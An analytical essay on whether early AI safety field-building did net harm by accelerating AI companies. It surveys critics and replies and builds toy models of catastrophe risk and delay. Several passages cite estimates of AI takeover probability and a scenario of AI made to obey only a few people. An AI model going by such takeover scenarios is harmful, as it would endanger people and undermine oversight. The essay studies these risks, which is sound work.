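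### Counting the companies and the safety movement by the same rule

Whichever rule someone chooses, they have to apply it to both sides of the account. For the but-for test, this follows from the subtraction. Let H be the harm from faster AI and G the good from added safety capacity, and let H₀ and G₀ be what they would have been without the advocates. The net effect is

(G − G₀) − (H − H₀)

H₀ and G₀ have to describe the same imagined world. If OpenAI does not exist in that world, neither does its safety team. Nobody leaves OpenAI to found Anthropic, so Anthropic does not publish the first safety framework. Paul Christiano does not leave OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Similar people might have done similar things elsewhere, but a critic who removes OpenAI has to estimate how much of this would have happened anyway, and can't assume the later safety movement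 would be unchanged.

Any causal test that counts the companies as a harm of early field-building must also count the later safety movement as a benefit, to the extent that the movement depended on the same people. The Shapley value leads to the same rule, because the advocates' shares in the harm and the good add up to their share in the whole only if both calculations use the same list of parties. In 2026 a commenter on *What just happened?* called breaking this rule "a kind of accounting fraud".

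Suppose the companies did 100 units of harm and the later safety movement did 80 units of good. Suppose the companies needed the advocates, founders, investors and engineers, and the safety movement needed the advocates, donors, mentors and recruits. The advocates' Shapley share is then a quarter of the harm and a quarter of the good.

| Rule for the companies | Rule for the safety movement | Advocates' balance |
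|---|---|---|
| But-for test | But-for test | −100 + 80 = −20 |
| Shapley value | Shapley value | −25 + 20 = −5 |
| But-for test | Shapley value | −100 + 20 = −80 |
| Shapley value | But-for test | −25 + 80 = +55 |

Critics who blame the advocates for everything OpenAI did, but credit them only with the researchers they personally recruited, take a position close to the third row. Defenders who call OpenAI inevitable, but treat the safety movement as the advocates' own creation, take one close to the fourth.

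Dividing credit and blame consistently does not settle every case. If only three parties had been necessary for the safety movement, the advocates' Shapley share would be about 27 units of its good and 25 units of the harm. Their balance would be slightly positive, although the world would still have been 20 units better without them. Whether early field-building did net harm depends on what the world would have been like without it, so the but-for test, applied to the whole early field at once, is the right one.

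The rule requires the same test for credit and blame, though the discounts for replaceability can differ if evidence supports the difference. The rule also applies to foresight, so a defender who excuses the companies' harm because nobody could have foreseen it should not claim credit for safety gains that nobody foresaw.

### Choosing what to do and judging what people did

The but-for test works best for choosing what to do next, with probabilities in place of known outcomes. In Parfit's 1988 draft, flooding threatens miners who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the right floodgate saves ten of them, closing the wrong one saves none, and closing a third saves nine wherever the miners are. Closing the third gate is the right choice, although anyone who knew where the miners were could save one more.

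A person who uses the but-for test should take other people's settled choices as given and talk to them about choices that are still open. If Bob has already paid, Alice should join him. If he hasn't, they should plan as if they were one donor and choose the separate projects, which produce 20 units rather than 15. With only one party, the Shapley value and the but-for test give the same answer. Two funders dominate AI safety grants, so such planning is practical for most of the money.

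The right rule for judging people afterwards depends on the purpose. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a prize because the shares add up to the whole prize. Compensating a victim can call for a different rule. Chockler and Halpern note that in American law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury, and the victim can sometimes recover full damages from whichever wrongdoer can pay. To decide how much blame someone deserves, we need to know their motives and their degree of responsibility in each situation they should have thought possible.

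Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI shows why the purpose of assigning credit or blame matters. A funder deciding whether to buy a board seat at an AI company today should ask what the seat would change, and the grant is useful only as evidence about that. Someone judging Holden Karnofsky, who approved of the grant and took the board seat that came with it, should ask what he could have known in 2017. He could not have known that OpenAI's staff would overturn the board's most important decision six years later. He might have foreseen that a board would struggle to control a company whose employees and investors stood to lose a great deal of money, though OpenAI was then still a nonprofit without investors.

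## Who has argued that the net effect was negative, and what were the replies?

Few critics have directly addressed whether the world would be better off if nobody had started the early AI safety field. Most have objected to one company or one kind of research, and the first notable objection appeared six days after OpenAI's launch.

### Objections to OpenAI before ChatGPT

In December 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, a response to OpenAI's plan to share its research with everyone. He thought AI might go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one. If so, a careless team would win a fair race, because a careful team has to spend years on testing. The careful team would need a long lead, which it would lose by publishing everything it learned. Alexander concluded that openness could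 be a serious mistake, though he granted that it would make it harder for one company or government to control AI.

Emails that OpenAI released in 2024 show that its founders saw the essay. One message recommended it to Musk, and Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI. Musk agreed. OpenAI later sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the model, so it partly accepted Alexander's conclusion, but a company that keeps its models secret can still push its rivals to move faster.

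The blogger Ben Hoffman argued in his 2017 essay *OpenAI Makes Humanity Less Safe* that a second laboratory made an arms race with DeepMind more likely, that companies in a race would neglect safety, and that publishing results would help people who cared even less about safety. The argument applies only if people can do something useful about the danger before superhuman AI arrives, since otherwise a shorter wait does no harm. Hoffman also described OpenAI as a failure of field-building, because donors had believed the warnings about AI but their money had made the problem worse.

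Musk's emails, which became public seven years later, support Hoffman's claim about a race, since they show Musk urging his colleagues to hurry because of DeepMind. Hoffman said less about what Google would have done without competitors, and he didn't estimate how much sooner AGI would come.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, later asked why people in the field so rarely criticised the AGI companies, though he did not judge the field's overall effect. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recommends reading the comments under Hoffman's and Shimi's posts to see how strongly people resisted such criticism. Ngo found very few other discussions from before ChatGPT. The most notable were Alexander's essay and a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who had worked there on WebGPT.

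### How common the doubt was

After ChatGPT, people in the field voiced this doubt more openly. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which 17 AI safety experts were asked about the field's biggest mistakes. Five of the experts thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Three complained that the field was too close to the companies.

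Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR AI, said the field "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Daniel Filan, another researcher, asked what people would think if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies. But he said only that it felt "a little bit true" that the field had contributed to a race, and he accepted that a movement needs some people working inside companies as well as protesters outside. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI's existence might be good overall, because ChatGPT had given the public experience of AI and made policymakers pay attention.

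The count of five out of 17 is a minimum, because it includes only people who raised the point, and the other twelve did not necessarily disagree. The interviewer chose people partly for seniority and variety of opinion, so the share may not hold for the whole field. Nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone interviewed already took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Other criticisms were more common. Nine people thought the field had relied too much on abstract argument, and eight thought it was too insular. Still, the doubt was not a fringe view among people who had made AI safety their career.

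### Ngo's charge

In July 2026, henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* asked whether effective altruists had helped build what they feared. The essay compares them to virologists, who were right that viruses could be extremely dangerous but may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic by making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Effective altruists similarly helped develop RLHF and the scaling laws that made huge training runs a safer investment.

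The essay also cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept quiet about how to build an atomic bomb and pushed for one only when Germany seemed to be building its own. henryaj thinks the field should perhaps have tried silence first too, since it isn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models. This is the weakest step in the argument, because Google and Nvidia were already training models larger than GPT-2 in 2019. The virus comparison depends on a disputed account of how the pandemic began. henryaj admits that all of this might have happened anyway.

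Ngo published *What just happened?* a month later. Much of it recounts the case histories of RLHF, scaling and chatbots, which he uses to judge the people involved. He argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI while claiming to advance safety, that they justified this with guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and that almost nobody in the field challenged them. He concludes that neither people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals nor communities that don't hold such people to account can be trusted with great power.

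Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for achieving the opposite of one's goal. He had described several forms of it in an earlier essay. A group may have enemies who set out to harm whatever it cares about. It may give other people the ideas or tools to do what it fears. Or it may work against its own aim, for example because its members would lose their standing if the problem went away. His example of giving other people ideas was the early AI safety advocates. He argued that they made many people aware of AGI but offered them few useful things to do about it, so much of that awareness led people to found companies.

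He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he says he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He has also written that he is unsure whether RLHF, evaluations and nearly all governance work help, harm or make no difference on average. He is confident, however, that people can easily bend reasoning about large-scale consequences towards whatever they already want to do.

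Ngo compares such reasoning to that of an investor who says the market is in a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. The plan could work in principle, but in practice investors misjudge how others will behave, and their money makes the bubble bigger.

He also describes how the field's idea of alignment research widened from Christiano's theories about supervising AI more capable than people, to RLHF, and then to Amodei's scaling of language models. People came to treat each as a central example of caring about alignment, though the last was two steps away from the original problem and nobody publicly questioned the steps. Some measurements support Ngo's complaint that alignment and capabilities research had become hard to tell apart. A commenter who had helped test a range of safety benchmarks reported that scores on about half of them correlated closely with general capability.

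### Was the reasoning self-serving?

Some of Ngo's evidence for bad faith is weak. He recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to language models, which he takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone could sincerely believe that a model trained mostly on human writing, with a little reinforcement learning at the end, is safer than one that learns everything by trial and error.

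Ngo's evidence about Christiano is more troubling. According to Ngo, the original version of Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF did not mention ChatGPT, which had appeared two months earlier and was the obvious test of the argument. Ngo says he can't rely on Christiano to notice whether his own past reasoning was wrong, though he does not accuse him of lying. Christiano did discuss ChatGPT at length when Habryka raised it, so he may have left it out because he misjudged what readers needed, not because he wanted to avoid the subject.

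Against the charge, a commenter also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who had no stake in OpenAI's success, had praised an early paper on RLHF. The paper, about training models to summarise text, showed that results get worse if a model is trained too hard to score well with the reward model, and Yudkowsky was glad that the researchers had expected this and measured it. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and it moved him somewhat towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

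Another commenter noted that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small alignment theory organisation, which would be odd if they were drawn to important-looking work. Ngo answered that prestige mostly affects where people go first, and that after a few years at a famous company they gain little more prestige by staying.

Leo Gao agreed with much of the history but did not recognise his own reasoning in it. His objections at the time show that people inside OpenAI could see the flaws, so the others can't simply say that nobody knew better.

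One commenter suggested that ordinary disagreement explains the rest. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work will worry less about making them more capable. So will someone who cares more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about the chance of survival. Such people could speed up AI without fooling themselves. This explanation is plausible, and it makes self-deception hard to prove against any one person, because people could take the same job whether they held these beliefs sincerely or for convenience.

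The word "pessimization" also drew criticism. *pessimization is just ordinary failure*, a LessWrong post, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most cases in which activists end up harming their cause, and that it is more useful to look at those mistakes directly. Ngo accepted that people could use the term to demoralise anyone who tries to do something valuable. He also said it should count heavily against the idea if he couldn't describe more precisely how pessimization happens. The objection has force here because the causes Ngo finds in the history are familiar ones, such as ambition, loyalty to an employer and fear of giving offence, and his argument works as well without the new word.

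### Does the charge need an estimate of the harm?

Sam Marks of Anthropic gave the most detailed reply. He thought he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He said that if the approach had made things worse, he should abandon it rather than argue that this time would be different, but he wanted a more careful count of the benefits before agreeing that it had. Ngo answered that such a count would require judging what would have happened otherwise, which he thinks nobody can do reliably.

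Ngo compared the race between the companies to the years before the First World War, when each government had sensible-sounding reasons to arm itself and together they produced a disaster. Marks thought the comparison applied to people trying to help their favourite company win, but less clearly to a medic, or to an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing this will also make the army more effective. Ngo thought the engineer was a good description of Marks's position. He added that if enough people who had hoped to prevent the war went to work on weapons, members of their movement could no longer tell who was sincere and who was making excuses, and could not act together.

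Marks and Ngo were closer on what people should do now. Marks thinks that speeding up a preferred company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world. He recommends organisations such as METR, Redwood and the UK's institute. He also recommends safety teams at the companies, which Ngo would discourage.

A commenter whom Ngo calls Lukas argued that a critic has to compare the harm of a speed-up with the benefits. Most of the people Ngo criticises, he said, believed that a speed-up was bad but that other benefits could outweigh it. Proving that they caused one would show that they had failed by their own standards only if they had believed that any speed-up was a disaster. Lukas thought the benefits were larger by a good margin.

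Ngo replied that he was accusing people of making excuses, not of causing a particular amount of harm. He proposed that the field treat arguments from hard-to-check counterfactuals as excuses by default, unless the person making them had shown unusual integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. Lukas accepted that a critic can sometimes expose excuses without measuring harm, by showing that someone's arguments are very bad or keep changing, but he wasn't convinced that Christiano's were or did. He preferred a community where people try honestly to reason about consequences, and sometimes fool themselves, to one with rules so strict that they also exclude good plans.

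Both are partly right. Ngo's charge bears mainly on whether the people involved should be trusted, while Lukas and Marks were asking about the effect. Careless people can get lucky, so early field-building could have done more good than harm even if Ngo is right about everything he claims. But a good result wouldn't show that those people should be trusted with the next decision.

A commenter whom Ngo calls Tom thought it implausible that the field had made alignment worse, at any given level of AI capability, than if it had never existed. But he thought it might well have done worse than if its members had avoided capabilities work and the AI companies. In that case, more of Anthropic's staff might have worked on alignment, for instance, and there might have been many more groups like Redwood and METR.

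Suppose, on an invented scale, that people's ability to make today's models safe is 50, and that it would have been 30 without the field and 70 if the field had avoided capabilities work. The field then did good but could have done twice as much. The comparison with 70 is a reason to criticise its strategy, but only the comparison with 30 bears on whether its net effect was negative.

Someone replied to Tom that it was confusing to say the field had "pessimised" alignment by falling short of 70. By that standard, effective altruism would have harmed animals when some of its members turned to the long-term future instead of factory farming. Tom thought the analogy was imperfect because moving from one cause to another is less suspicious than moving from "advance alignment" to "put ourselves in charge", particularly if people didn't announce the second aim at the start.

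### Two other replies

One defender denied that the field's part in building AI was harmful at all, for reasons much like Karnofsky's for staying at the companies. The defender argued that if everyone worried about the risk had stayed away for the past fifteen years, AI would still have come, though more slowly, from companies whose heads said nothing about extinction, and anyone who raised the subject with a senator would have looked like a complete outsider. The defender also doubted that researchers would have achieved much in the extra years if they had been too afraid of advancing AI to study how it worked.

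The public warnings are a real benefit, though this depends on the leaders of rival laboratories having no other reason to worry. Ngo replied that people saying they care about extinction is poor evidence that the concern will guide their decisions.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, largely agreed with Ngo about the problem but doubted his solution. In early 2023 his group discussed giving language models space to work through problems, as people do on paper, and other fairly obvious ways to make them more capable, but published none of it. Kulveit thinks that a version of the group that had pursued these ideas might have grown and made its members richer and better known. The real group had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. He argued that most people can't make these sacrifices for long without their beliefs drifting towards whatever is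 rewarded, so the field needs better incentives more than better people. Ngo said he was mainly trying to reach the few people who could make such sacrifices, since a few early writers had been enough to start the field.

### The argument over capacity-building

In 2026, Asya Bergal's case for more capacity-building, as many funders call field-building, led to the most direct dispute about its net effect. A commenter argued that capacity-building had, loosely speaking, produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, its effect so far has probably been "strongly net negative". The commenter added that it was not clear they should count.

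Oliver Habryka thought a strongly negative effect was quite plausible but not obvious. He said that anyone who counts the harms so broadly has to count the benefits as broadly, including the field's long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and its position as one of the few places people turn to understand what is happening. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the companies' acceleration of AI.

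Bergal was not persuaded that the net effect was negative, for similar reasons. She did not believe the acceleration had lost the world many useful years. She thought that without the movement, the world would face the same risks with less understanding and less useful time to prepare. She also expected new programmes to speed up AI much less than old ones had.

Her claim about preparation time is the part most open to dispute. If the early field did bring AGI forward, there would have been more time before AGI without it. Her claim makes sense only if people would have been unaware of the danger for most of that extra time, and so would have spent fewer years preparing.

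Habryka also thought that asking about capacity-building as a whole obscured a difference between programmes. He wrote that some actively undermine what others have achieved, so he expects some kinds to be extremely good for the world and others extremely bad. His rough test is where a programme sends people. He expects harm from programmes that send them to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and good results from programmes that put them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He admitted that no short rule captures the whole distinction.

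If Habryka is right, the early field's net effect could be close to zero even though its gains and losses were both large. A single total would then be little help to a funder deciding which programmes to copy.

In another forum discussion, one participant guessed that Yudkowsky's part in building the safety field more than made up for his effect on timelines, partly because extra time helps little if few people are using it. Someone replied that this might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, but that the two companies account for a huge share of the past decade's progress.

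### Why nobody has published the full sum

None of these critics or defenders gives a complete numerical account, and nobody else seems to have published one. A commenter on *What just happened?* hoped that someone would attempt it "using numbers instead of just vibes". Partial estimates exist, including Christiano and Habryka's for ChatGPT and the MATS figures on how many capabilities recruits offset one safety researcher, but they measure different things.

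Estimating the net effect requires knowing how much earlier AGI will arrive because of early field-building, how many safety researchers would have entered the field anyway, and what a lost year is worth. People disagree about each of these by large factors. The value of a lost year, for example, depends heavily on whether the safety field grows steadily over time or in response to AI progress. Even if someone calculated a precise total, its sign might depend entirely on an assumption like this one.

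The people best placed to reduce the uncertainty have also written little about it. Ngo observes that almost none of those who most influenced the field, such as Yudkowsky, Shulman and Karnofsky, have published an honest account of what they got right and wrong. Christiano's defence of RLHF is a partial exception. Some of the others are bound by confidentiality or still work in the industry, and anyone who published such an account would be judging their own career.

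Both camps also have reasons not to attempt a full account. Ngo expects that people would skew the figures to suit themselves, so he prefers to judge character. Funders such as Bergal are deciding what to fund next, and if new programmes speed up AI only slightly, the damage done by old ones hardly affects that decision. A full account would be most useful to the people Ngo is writing for, who are deciding whom to trust, but he doesn't think numbers can help them.

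## Which assumptions change the answer?

The full sum needs only a handful of numbers, though nobody knows any of them well. The simplest version uses three. Let c be the number of percentage points by which the early field's added safety capacity lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe, a the number of points by which each lost year raises it, and s the speed-up in years. The net effect is

c − a × s

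and the field breaks even if the speed-up was c/a years. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose c is 2. If each lost year costs 1 point, the early field could have sped up AI by two years before doing net harm. If each lost year costs 4 points, it could have sped up AI by only six months. Six months to two years was also the most plausible range for the actual speed-up, so within that range the sign depends on what a lost year costs.

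Unlike the person-year formula, this one measures effects on risk, so it can include things other than research. As long as safety is all that counts, the answer doesn't depend on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Suppose the chance is 50%, the early field removed 4% of that risk, and each year of research removes another 2%. Then c is 2, a is 1, and the break-even speed-up is two years. If the chance is only 5%, the same fractions make c 0.2 and a 0.1, and the break-even speed-up is still two years. The chance of catastrophe starts to matter once the sum includes other reasons to want AI earlier or later.

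### What a lost year costs

The 1-point figure comes from Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which compares AI with other threats to humanity's survival. McAleese guessed that superhuman AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something as permanent. He thought the chance might have been 90% or more without any alignment work. He guessed that each further year of alignment work would lower the risk by about one point, so the problem would take roughly 50 years to solve. He claimed his estimates were accurate only to within a factor of ten.

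More recent estimates are much higher. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if hardly anyone tries to prevent one and at 7% if the world has about ten years of lead time for safety work. Spread evenly over those ten years, the drop is nearly 7 points a year, though some of it comes from governments cooperating and companies spending more on safety.

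The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) considers the takeoff, the period between AI that can do all of a company's coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of takeover, and regulation could cut that risk to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. The group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so regulators could lengthen the takeoff by roughly a year. If the extra time accounted for the entire reduction, that year would lower the risk by about 35 percentage points.

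Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built an economic model on the AI Futures Project's numbers. In it, if a company spent all its computing power on safety research, the danger from any given AI model would halve every 2.9 months. Pausing for one month at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Doing only safety research at first, then developing AI at the original pace, could lower it to 8%. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgements, so his results don't confirm them. He stresses that nobody has measured that productivity.

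The estimates of 1 point and 35 points differ mostly because they concern different years. The AI Futures Project's extra year falls inside the takeoff, while McAleese's is an ordinary year long before it. An early speed-up brings the takeoff forward but need not shorten it. So 1 to 7 points seems a better estimate than 35 for judging the early field, unless the companies the field helped create also shortened the takeoff by racing one another.

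### Reasons to want AI sooner

McAleese also counted other dangers the world faces while it waits for AI, since a well-behaved superhuman AI could protect people from most of them. The risk from some, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, accumulates steadily. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he put this risk at about 0.003 points a year, about one three-hundredth of what a year of alignment work would remove. If these were the only other dangers, waiting a thousand years for AI would add only about 3 points of risk.

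Other new technologies also bring dangers, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese put the risk from these at about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, still far less than McAleese's 1 point for alignment work. The risk may not be spread evenly, though, and he thought hurrying AI could make sense if these other risks were larger than the risk from AI or were growing. He preferred to slow the other dangerous technologies as well as AI.

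*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year while other dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Under those assumptions, people should wait to deploy AGI until the risk from AI is about 1%, when another year of research would remove only as much risk as the other dangers add. Starting from 50%, that would take about 37 years.

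None of these calculations includes deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime, about 170,000 a day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that AI could give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, building superhuman AI at once would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. When his model also allows waiting for AI to become safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longer for people who value the distant future less, and shorter if the old, sick and poor get extra weight.

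Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore often recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing before wide release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, the speed-up in AI from early field-building may have helped, provided that someone can pause before wide release.

His model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year to produce a life expectancy of 40 years. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. A delay of a few years would therefore harm people now alive less than a third as much as the model implies.

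In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to live happy lives and for the world not to end. Another commenter said the answer followed almost entirely from assuming that only the present generation counts and that only AI could extend its life. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He agreed that better medicine for ageing would justify a longer wait, but said progress there had been slow.

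A rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum values a one-day delay of AGI at $500 million. The charity evaluator GiveWell can save about 30,000 lives with an extra $300 million, or roughly 50 cents per day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, delaying it by a day gives ten billion people a combined expected gain of one billion days of life, which would cost $500 million at GiveWell's price. Commenters pointed out that the 50-cent price reflects what charities can buy, not what a day of life is worth, and that nobody has a project that could delay AGI by a day for $500 million.

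The estimate also leaves out the other 90% of cases, in which AI goes well and a day's delay means that another 170,000 people die before it can help them. If AI would have given each of them more than about 18 extra years, the delay loses more years of life than it gains. But the calculation includes only the benefit of postponing a catastrophe, and a day of delay that also makes the catastrophe less likely is worth much more.

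In a 2025 online exchange, two people discussed how much existential risk a year of delay would have to remove to be worthwhile. One said about 0.1 percentage points. The other thought this far too tolerant of risk and guessed that society would set the level nearer 0.01, since no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get AGI a year sooner. The first person explained that the 0.1 mainly reflected a different worry, that each year brought about a 1% chance of some shock that left powerful AI under worse government. Without that worry, the first person's figure was 0.002, below the other's 0.01. Both 0.1 and 0.002 assumed that America was already taking strong action and had delayed AI for many years.

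To compare these figures, the table shows how many percentage points of added catastrophe risk would cancel out the benefit of having AI a year sooner.

| Reason for wanting AI sooner | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive, at the constant rate in Bostrom's model | up to 2.5 |
| Deaths of people now alive, at the actual rate | up to 0.75 |
| The first person's figure, including the chance of worse government | 0.1 |
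| Danger from other new technologies, spread over the century | 0.08 |
| The second person's guess at what society would accept | 0.01 |
| Steady dangers such as nuclear war | 0.003 |
| The first person's figure for the benefits alone | 0.002 |

The top two figures are upper limits because faster AI saves these people only if AI goes well. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the 0.75 figure falls to just under 0.4.

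### Who holds power when AI arrives

The answer also depends on the chance of worse government, because the early field may have changed who will control powerful AI as well as when it arrives. Amodei argues that there is no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If he is right, putting a careful company in front could be worth more than the time lost.

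A lead is worth most if the leader uses it to slow down, but the lead doesn't last long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that pauses alone with a rival six months behind. In the model, the rival overtakes the leader after about 12 months, whether a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months or 36.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf opposes leaving the decision to company leaders at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. If Karpf is right, careful founders are worth less than Amodei thinks, and a field that put its hopes in them may have left governments less able to act.

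Who holds power also matters even if nobody loses control of AI. One of Bostrom's critics feared that a few people could make AI obey only them and permanently dominate everyone else, an outcome the critic thought might be worse than extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who care about the far future should try to influence the values, institutions and distribution of power that may become permanent this century, as well as reduce the risk of catastrophe. An estimate in percentage points of catastrophe risk leaves out these differences unless someone converts them into the same units.

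### Five positions

The fuller sum needs two more terms. Let b be the benefit of having AI a year sooner, apart from safety research, and d the benefit from any change in who leads. Both are in points of catastrophe risk, and d is negative if the change was for the worse. The net effect is then

c + d − (a − b) × s

If b is larger than a, speeding up AI is good in itself. The numbers in the next table illustrate each position and are not its defenders' published estimates.

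| Position | c | d | a | b | s (years) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs long serial work | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | −2.9 |
| Alignment is mostly engineering that needs capable models | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | +1.6 |
| AI progress was overdetermined | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Catastrophe is unlikely and earlier AI is a benefit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Who leads matters most, and the field put a careful company ahead | 2 | +3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | +3.1 |
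| Who leads matters most, and the field mainly added rivals | 2 | −3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −2.9 |

Someone who agrees with Nate Soares that alignment includes long tasks that more people can't speed up will set *a* high, and will set *c* low because recruits can't make up the lost time. The same view supports very long delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, for its own reasons, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

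The engineering position is close to Amodei's. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are a "gold mine" by comparison. On this view, bringing forward both the useful models and the dangerous ones does little harm, because what matters is the time between them. A critic can reply that the companies that came out of the early field are now racing through that period.

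If other companies would have built the same systems soon after, s is close to zero and almost any safety gain makes the total positive. But the safety gain also has to be discounted for work that would have happened anyway, so c is 1 instead of 2 in the table.

The fourth position assumes only a few percent chance of catastrophe, so both the safety gain and the harm from a lost year are tiny. The result is positive almost entirely because of the people who would otherwise die waiting. Someone who gives no special weight to people now alive could replace 0.7 with 0.01, which would make the net effect almost zero.

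The last two rows have the same safety gain and speed-up, and differ only in whether the field improved or worsened the set of leading companies. A defender of the field can point to Anthropic's safety framework and its delay in training its next model, while a critic can point to the race between OpenAI and Google.

### Ranking the assumptions

The baseline is a nearly balanced case in which c and a are both 2, b is 0.1, d is zero and the speed-up is one year. Its net effect is +0.1. To help identify which input matters most, the table shows the effect of changing one input at a time across a range that informed people might defend.

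| Input | Range | Net effect across the range | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of who leads (d) | −7 to +7 points | −6.9 to +7.1 | 14 |
| Cost of a lost year (a) | 0.1 to 7 points | +2.0 to −4.9 | 6.9 |
| Safety gain (c) | 0.5 to 5 points | −1.4 to +3.1 | 4.5 |
| Speed-up (s) | 6 months to 2 years | +1.1 to −1.8 | 2.9 |
| Benefit of a year sooner (b) | 0.002 to 2.5 points | 0 to +2.5 | 2.5 |

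The 7-point estimate for the effect of who leads assumes that a good outcome is 20 points more likely if the more careful company gets there first, and that the early field changed that company's chance of getting there first by about 33 points. The low estimate for the harm of losing a year makes sense if safety work advances mostly with AI progress rather than with time. The range for the safety gain assumes that all safety work together reduces risk by 10 points, and that the advocates are responsible for between 5% and 50% of that reduction.

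The ranking depends on these ranges, and some of them are wide mainly because nobody has studied the question. If the speed-up could have been as long as four years, as one commenter on Ngo's history allowed, the low end of its row would be −5.6, and it would matter about as much as the harm from a lost year. These two inputs are multiplied together, so whether OpenAI sped up AI by one year or two matters little if a lost year does 0.1 points of harm, but a great deal if it does 7.

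Company records could be the most useful evidence for estimating the size of the speed-up. Google's internal plans from 2019 to 2021 would show whether and when it intended to train a model the size of GPT-3. Similar records from Nvidia and Facebook would also help. Any estimate would still depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but the range of plausible answers would be much narrower.

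How much of the safety gain would have come anyway is also a factual question, and asking people how they entered the field has already produced some evidence. It is much harder to find out how far that gain lowers the risk, or how much harm a lost year does, because both depend on how productive safety research is. Researchers could train models of similar ability with the safety methods of different years and compare how often they misbehave. That would measure progress on problems that testers can see, but not on the hidden problems that worry Soares most. A takeover would happen at most once, so nobody can check a 50% estimate of its probability by counting cases.

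Assumptions about who leads AI development are partly factual, since companies' conduct before and after incidents shows how careful they are. It's much less clear who would have led without early safety field-building, though Google is the obvious guess. Whether a careful American company should have more power than a government, or than several rivals that check one another, is a political judgement that no track record could settle.

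The benefit of having AI sooner depends most on values. Evidence can show how many people die each year and perhaps how quickly AI could cure diseases, but not how much future generations should count. This disagreement matters only when the risk is fairly low. If each year of research removes 2% of the remaining risk, someone who counts only people now alive should want AI sooner when the chance of catastrophe is below about 27%, using the actual death rate. The threshold falls to 5% for someone who values having AI a year sooner at 0.1 percentage points of risk, and to 0.5% for someone who values it at 0.01 points. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, all three would prefer the extra year of research.
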